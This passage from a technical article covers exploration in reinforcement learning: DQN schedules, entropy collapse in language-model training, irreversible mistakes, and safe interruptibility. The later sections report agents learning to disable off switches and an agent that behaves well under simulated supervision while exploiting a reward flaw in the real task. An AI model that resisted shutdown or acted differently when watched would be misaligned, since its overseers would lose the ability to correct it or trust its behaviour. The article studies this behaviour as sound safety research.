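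The two cost functions agree on the two state-action pairs that the second solution's greedy policy uses. Its estimates are therefore right for everything the agent normally does and wrong only for the actions it avoids, like the decoys that trap a greedy agent in a bandit. In the first state, it puts the cost of the avoided action at 8.57, whereas trying that action once and then returning to the usual policy would cost 5.10. The usual action costs 6.56 and the optimal policy 2.92. (These figures, apart from 8.57 and 2.92, come from solving the Bellman equations with the paper's costs and probabilities.)

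The agent still tries the avoided actions, because ε stays at 0.001. In a table, that would be enough, because each action has its own entry and rare data eventually correct it. Here, all the data adjust the same two weights, and the common data outweigh the rare data. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point chosen so that about half the runs would end at each solution. With uniformly random behaviour, the only solution is the correct one.

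Random behaviour does not always help, though. In another of their examples, with a single weight, data from a fixed random policy can leave Q-learning with no solution, or with two solutions and some starting points from which the weight diverges. Nearly greedy behaviour keeps the weight bounded in both cases. They suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the best policy. If each run independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing, five runs all fail about 3 per cent of the time.

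### Why DQN never stops exploring

Neural networks are even harder to analyse because their estimates are not linear in the weights. Liu and colleagues list four convergence analyses of neural Q-learning from 2020 to 2023, three of which assume a fixed behaviour policy. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) covers epsilon-greedy exploration and compares its theory with experiments on the video game Pong. Practitioners chose their exploration schedules long before these analyses existed.

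The best-known schedule comes from DQN, the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2015. *Averaged-DQN* (2016), which copies their set-up, lowers ε linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and then holds it there. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) uses the same values but counts the million in frames. Averaged-DQN trains for 120 million frames, with four frames per step, so ε reaches 0.1 within the first 4 per cent of training whether the million refers to steps or frames.

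This schedule isn't GLIE, because ε stays at 0.1 and so the agent never becomes greedy in the limit. It formally meets the infinite exploration condition, since in a game with 18 actions each one keeps a probability of at least 0.55 per cent. But that condition only concerns states that the agent visits infinitely often, and in a run of realistic length most screens never recur. As Wang and Vinel point out, an agent cannot visit every state-action pair infinitely often when the state space is very large or continuous.

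DQN's design gives a practical reason to keep a floor on exploration. DQN trains on random samples from a memory of its last million steps, so a million steps after exploration stopped, that memory would contain only greedy play. A table would preserve what the agent had learned about actions it no longer tried, but a network's estimates for them keep drifting as it trains on other data. As in the two-armed problem, greedy play corrects estimates that drift too high but not those that drift too low. Wang and Vinel add that an agent stuck in one region uses much of its network's capacity to describe that region.

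The floor on ε can hurt the agent's play because some decisions stay random. Atari games run at 60 frames per second and the agent chooses an action every four frames, so it makes 15 decisions per second. At ε = 0.1, it makes about three random decisions every two seconds. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) uses a floor of 0.01 for DQN, or about one random decision every seven seconds.

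Lowering ε gradually is not always useful either. *Mastering the Game of Sungka from Random Play* (2019) trained DQN agents to play a board game against an opponent that moved at random. A constant ε of 0.05 gave faster and more stable training than lowering it from 0.9 to 0.05, probably because the opponent's random moves already led to varied positions. Both agents reached human-level play.

Distributed agents can replace the schedule over time with a spread of rates. In Ape-X, which Horgan and colleagues introduced in 2018, many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to one learner. Of N copies, number i (counting from 0) explores at the constant rate

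ε_i = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

The exploration rates range from 0.4 to about 0.0007, with a median of 0.016. The most random copies supply unusual situations throughout training, and the least random ones get far into a game because they make few random mistakes. No copy becomes greedy in the limit, but the learner's updates are off-policy, so it can use data from all of them. The designer no longer has to guess when exploration should end, but many copies run at rates that are too high or too low for the current stage of learning.

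### Language models have no fixed schedule

In 2025 and 2026, many developers trained language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the better ones more likely. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model gives each token v a score z_v, called a logit, and picks v with probability proportional to exp(z_v/τ).

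Sampling from a language model looks like Boltzmann exploration, but the logits are not Q-values. The usual training algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities directly, so the convergence theorems for Q-learning and SARSA do not apply. Infinite exploration is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings. For the same reason, the finite-time and regret bounds for tabular methods, which grow with the number of states and actions, are too large to be useful. The convergence theorem for softmax policy gradients does not apply either, because it requires exact gradients and separate probabilities for every state, which language models lack.

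Developers usually measure exploration by the policy's entropy. At one position in the text it is

H = −Σ_v π(v) ln π(v)

where π(v) is the probability of token v. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this definition. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities spread out. The designer sets the sampling temperature, but training changes the logits, so the amount of exploration depends on the learning itself.

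Without countermeasures, entropy often falls quickly, a problem known as entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. About three quarters of both the fall in entropy and the gain in test performance came in the first twelfth of training. They found that performance R followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

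where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The model gains performance by giving up entropy, and the gains end at b − a when the entropy is gone. The curve describes runs without countermeasures, so it doesn't prove that a model with higher entropy would end up better.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a single training run of a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every choice were between two tokens, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from 4.7 to 1.3 per cent, and its chance of appearing at least once in eight samples at a given position would have fallen from 32 to 10 per cent. If Cui and colleagues' curve applied to this run, the agent would have used up about two thirds of the improvement available at the start.

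The loss of variety matters because many of these algorithms, such as GRPO, score each answer relative to the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Like the greedy agent in the bandit, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no data that would correct it. In terms of the tabular theory, collapse makes the policy greedy without infinite exploration.

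### Why entropy falls, and what slows it

An update can lower or raise entropy, depending on which option earns the reward. Suppose a model picks between two options with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, for an entropy of 0.33. The correct option earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. An option's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, and an update multiplies each probability by exp(advantage), then rescales them to sum to 1. If the common option is correct, its probability rises to 96 per cent and entropy falls to 0.17. If the rare option is correct, the common option's probability falls to 77 per cent and entropy rises to 0.54.

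Entropy generally falls when advantage and log-probability are positively correlated. A pretrained model is usually more accurate where it is confident, so training mostly reinforces choices that were already likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. It also finds that the clipping threshold, the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data affect entropy.

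The clipping threshold limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With the common limit of 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can rise to 100. The limit mainly holds back rare tokens. DAPO, a training method published by Yu and colleagues in 2025, raises the limit on increases to 28 per cent and keeps the limit on decreases at 20.

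Raising the sampling temperature is another common remedy, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). If training keeps pushing the logits apart, a fixed higher temperature can only delay the collapse. When two tokens' logits differ by 4.3, raising τ from 1 to 2 increases the less likely token's probability from 1.3 to 10 per cent. Once the difference has doubled to 8.6, that probability is back at 1.3 per cent.

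Other methods change the updates themselves. Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the correlation between advantage and log-probability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* objects that this divides tokens into only two groups and may over-penalise some that are informative for exploration. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* combines a similar restriction on low-entropy tokens with a curriculum that starts with prompts for which the model's answers vary little in meaning.

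*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) sorts updates by whether they raise or lower entropy and rescales the two groups to balance them. It reports that this method performed best among those compared, using two base models and six mathematics benchmarks. This supports controlling entropy better than the curve does, although it covers only mathematics. More entropy is not always better, since *What Broke & Why* also describes the opposite failure, in which entropy explodes and the model's output becomes incoherent.

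The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two approaches that come closer to the tabular theory. One rewards answers that the model has rarely given before. Final answers to a mathematics problem repeat, even though whole texts almost never do, so counting them can direct exploration much as visit counts do in a table.

The other approach treats a mathematics problem as a tree of choices with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and gets an optimal policy from the Q-values of a fixed random policy. This works because a choice has a positive value under random behaviour exactly when it can still lead to a correct answer. The agent needs no exploration schedule, but measuring these values can take very long. On a combination lock that requires 20 correct choices between two actions, the right first choice has a value of about one in 524,000 under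 uniformly random behaviour and the wrong one has a value of zero, so the agent would typically need hundreds of thousands of attempts to tell them apart.

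## What if some mistakes are permanent, or people interrupt the agent?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that an agent can't learn about high rewards in states it can no longer reach. The assumption rules out permanent mistakes, such as a serious car crash. If a task does contain such mistakes, the exploration that the convergence theorems require will eventually produce one.

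### One absorbing state

Suppose a robot moves between a depot and a ledge above a pit. At the depot, both actions give no reward and lead to the ledge. On the ledge, "back" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the depot, while "jump" gives no reward and leads to the pit. The pit is absorbing, meaning that every action there keeps the robot in the pit, and none gives any reward. With γ = 0.9, going back has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26 and jumping has a value of 0.

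Let the agent's estimates rank the two actions correctly from the start, and let it explore with probability 1/n(s) at its nth visit to a state. At the nth visit to the ledge it jumps with probability 1/(2n), so the probability that it has not jumped after n visits is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) ⋯ (1 − 1/(2n)) ≈ 1/√(πn)

The probability that the agent has not yet jumped is 5.6 per cent after 100 visits and 0.06 per cent after a million. The jump probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent eventually ends up in the pit with probability one, by the same argument that guarantees exploration in a communicating MDP. With a constant ε of 0.1, half of all agents have jumped by the 14th visit. With ε = 1/n(s)², 36 per cent never jump, because that schedule fades too fast for infinite exploration.

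Optimism makes things worse, because an R-MAX agent assumes that any action it has not tried enough leads to the largest possible reward. It therefore jumps once it has learned what "back" does, if not earlier.

An agent stuck in the pit can still count as GLIE. The definition by Singh and colleagues covers only states that the agent visits infinitely often, and the pit is now the only one. But Q-learning's convergence condition fails, because the agent jumps at most once and so can't keep updating its Q-value for jumping.

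A cleverer algorithm would not help without further assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, every algorithm chooses wrongly half the time.

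### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. They consider agents that can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that are not MDPs. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value still attainable from its current position. This is a mild demand, since even an agent in the pit meets it when no policy does better there.

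The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible, so the agent stops getting recurring opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated.

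The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose the agent had endless opportunities for some course of action but took only nine of them. Another computable environment behaves identically up to the tenth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so in the second environment it would never make the tenth attempt and would not be asymptotically optimal. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least p each time, the agent survives k attempts with probability at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

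Calling the agent "incapacitated" is an interpretation. The theorem shows only that the agent loses its opportunities to destroy itself, and a good fence could have the same effect. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity for this to happen, though they grant that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program.

The argument assumes that the agent must eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Without that requirement, a Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action at the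 outset is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, which avoids the risk of further exploration but may mean missing a better reward.

### Resets and mentors

Simulators and games avoid permanent mistakes by starting over. *Deep SPI* (2025) defines an episodic process as an MDP with a reset state that gives zero reward and leads back to the start with probability one. A fall then affects only the rest of that episode. If the risk of a fall is at most 0.001 per step, the chance that a 100-step episode ends in a fall is at most 9.5 per cent.

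Agents without resets can survive forever even if they can't avoid the hazards completely, so *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) overstates the danger when it says they inevitably end up in an irreversible state. If no single step is certain to be fatal, the probability of surviving forever is zero only when the risks have an infinite sum. The 36 per cent above survive because their risks have a finite sum.

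The designer has to keep resets out of the value estimates. If a reset moved the robot from the pit to the depot after one step, and the update treated this as an ordinary transition, jumping would seem to be worth 3.84 instead of 0. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes a method that sends the agent back to the start at random times but makes no update for the reset, so the optimal policy in the tabular case stays the same.

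A simulator protects an agent only against the dangers it simulates, and Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment. Cohen and colleagues list other responses, including penalizing risk, restricting the agent to actions it can probably undo, and having it ask for help. Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, handing over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, this probability goes to zero, while Mentee's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

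They tested an approximate version in a ten-by-ten grid with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Its exploration is safe, but it may still walk into a trap while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

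Plaut and colleagues prove a bound on regret relative to the mentor, so the full loss from a fall that the mentor would have avoided counts as regret. Their agent asks for help unless the mentor has already shown it the action it intends to take, in a sufficiently similar state. They prove that the total extra risk of irreparable damage over T steps is at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. One such error can reduce the total reward by at most T, so the regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and so is the number of requests for help. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten, so an agent with ten-dimensional states might still be asking for help half the time.

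*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent abstains when an input looks unfamiliar. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret in the worst case.

### When an operator takes over

People can also step in without being asked, which changes the data the agent learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. Going outside therefore earns less reward than it would without the interruptions, so the robot may learn to stay inside or to disable the button that shuts it down.

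"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes overriding the robot's actions instead of moving it. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. An agent is safely interruptible if, even as θ rises to 1, its own policy still becomes the one that would be optimal if there were no more interruptions.

Another of their examples, adapted to the warehouse, shows how the algorithms differ. Sorting gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the robot inside. Carrying a box out or in gives a reward of 1. Whenever the robot is outside, the operator presses the button, which makes the robot walk in empty-handed for no reward. With γ = 0.5 and θ close to 1, the estimates converge to about the following values.

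| Action | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Inside: carry a box out | 2 | 1.45 |
| Inside: sort | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Outside: carry a box in | 2 | 1.9 |
| Outside: walk in empty-handed | 1 | 0.9 |

Q-learning's target for carrying a box out uses the highest estimated value of any action outside, which is 2, whatever the operator makes the robot do next. SARSA's target uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, which is almost always walking in empty-handed, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The correction for non-greedy next actions in the SARSA proof no longer goes to zero. Orseau and Armstrong remove this bias with Safe-SARSA, which computes the target from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

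*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends both results to any case where the executed action differs from the chosen one, for example because of a safety filter or a damaged motor. The update must be applied to the action the robot executed. If the robot's log recorded "carry a box in" whenever the operator made it walk in empty-handed, Q-learning would also learn to stay inside.

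They also ran experiments on small grids adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Q-learning and a SARSA variant similar to Safe-SARSA left an off switch alone, while ordinary SARSA and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest reward, learned to disable it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. The two algorithms that ignored the off switch also ignored the whisky's effect on their actions, so they drank it.

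### How quickly may the button become reliable?

Q-learning still has to try every action, and interruptions can prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore extend GLIE to a condition they call int-GLIE. The agent's own policy must become greedy in the limit, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, even with interruptions.

The hardest case is a state where the operator always presses the button and the interruption policy never takes a certain action. An agent with m actions takes that one only if the press has no effect and the agent then happens to explore it. This has a probability of at least

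(1 − θ) × ε/m

and these probabilities must sum to infinity over the visits to the state. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule is

ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s)

with c and c′ above 0 and at most 1. The product is cc′/(m n(s)), which has an infinite sum. With c′ = 1, one press in ten still fails at the 100th visit to a state, and the failure rate drops to one in a thousand only at the millionth.

More generally, if ε falls like n(s)^(−a) and the failure rate 1 − θ falls like n(s)^(−b), then a + b must be at most 1. The button can become reliable faster only if exploration fades more slowly. With the ordinary GLIE schedule ε = c/n(s), the failure rate can fall no faster than about 1/ln n(s).

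If all states use the same step count t, the paper's schedule is ε = c/ln t and θ = 1 − c′/ln t. The agent may need many uninterrupted exploratory moves in a row to reach a distant state, but the sum of any fixed power of 1/ln t over all steps is infinite. With c′ = 1, about 7 per cent of button presses fail after a million steps, and reducing this to 1 per cent takes about 10⁴³ steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

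These schedules do not prevent permanent mistakes. Suppose the operator presses the button at every visit to the ledge to force the robot back. With c = c′ = 1, the robot jumps at the nth visit with probability 1/√n × 1/(2√n) = 1/(2n), the same as without an operator and with ε = 1/n(s). It therefore ends up in the pit with probability one. Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to stop a robot before it does something irreversible, but their theorem for Q-learning assumes a communicating MDP. A button that always works would keep the robot out of the pit, but the robot would never learn what jumping does. If its initial estimate of the value of jumping were too high, it would jump as soon as the operator was away.

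They also construct a safely interruptible agent for all deterministic computable environments, some of which contain traps. Their definition of optimality, like Cohen and colleagues', only requires the agent to do as well as possible from its current position, so falling into a trap doesn't count against it.

### Agents that can predict the operator

The Q-learning result applies to finite tables and infinite time, so it doesn't limit how the agent treats the interrupt button while it is still learning. It also relies on an update that assumes the agent can always take the best next action. An agent that predicts what the operator will do and how that affects its reward has a reason to interfere with interruptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes Orseau and Armstrong's approach as restricted to state spaces that exclude the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

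In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward function during the simulation. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning earned less reward because its policy tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor detected the problem and aborted the real task.

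*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function makes an agent that only maximises expected discounted reward meet all five standard conditions for accepting human correction. The result holds for a class of partially observable tasks where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward.

The result for Q-learning also doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups these methods with SARSA as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends making AI agents interruptible through shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with, rather than relying on the learning algorithm. It warns that a sufficiently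 capable agent may resist shutdown.

Sometimes an agent should take interruptions into account. If an operator switches a robot off at two every morning, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong note that planning for such interruptions may require a completely different solution.

Interruptions can also cause harm after learning has ended. In an MDP, an agent that regains control can choose well from the current state alone, but a drone with limited sensors has to rely on its memory of earlier observations, and during an override that memory fills with the results of someone else's manoeuvres. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found in simulations that such interruptions made collisions more likely after the drone regained control. Giving the drone's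 network information about the interruption reduced these collisions by up to 74 per cent, without making the drone fly worse in uninterrupted flights.
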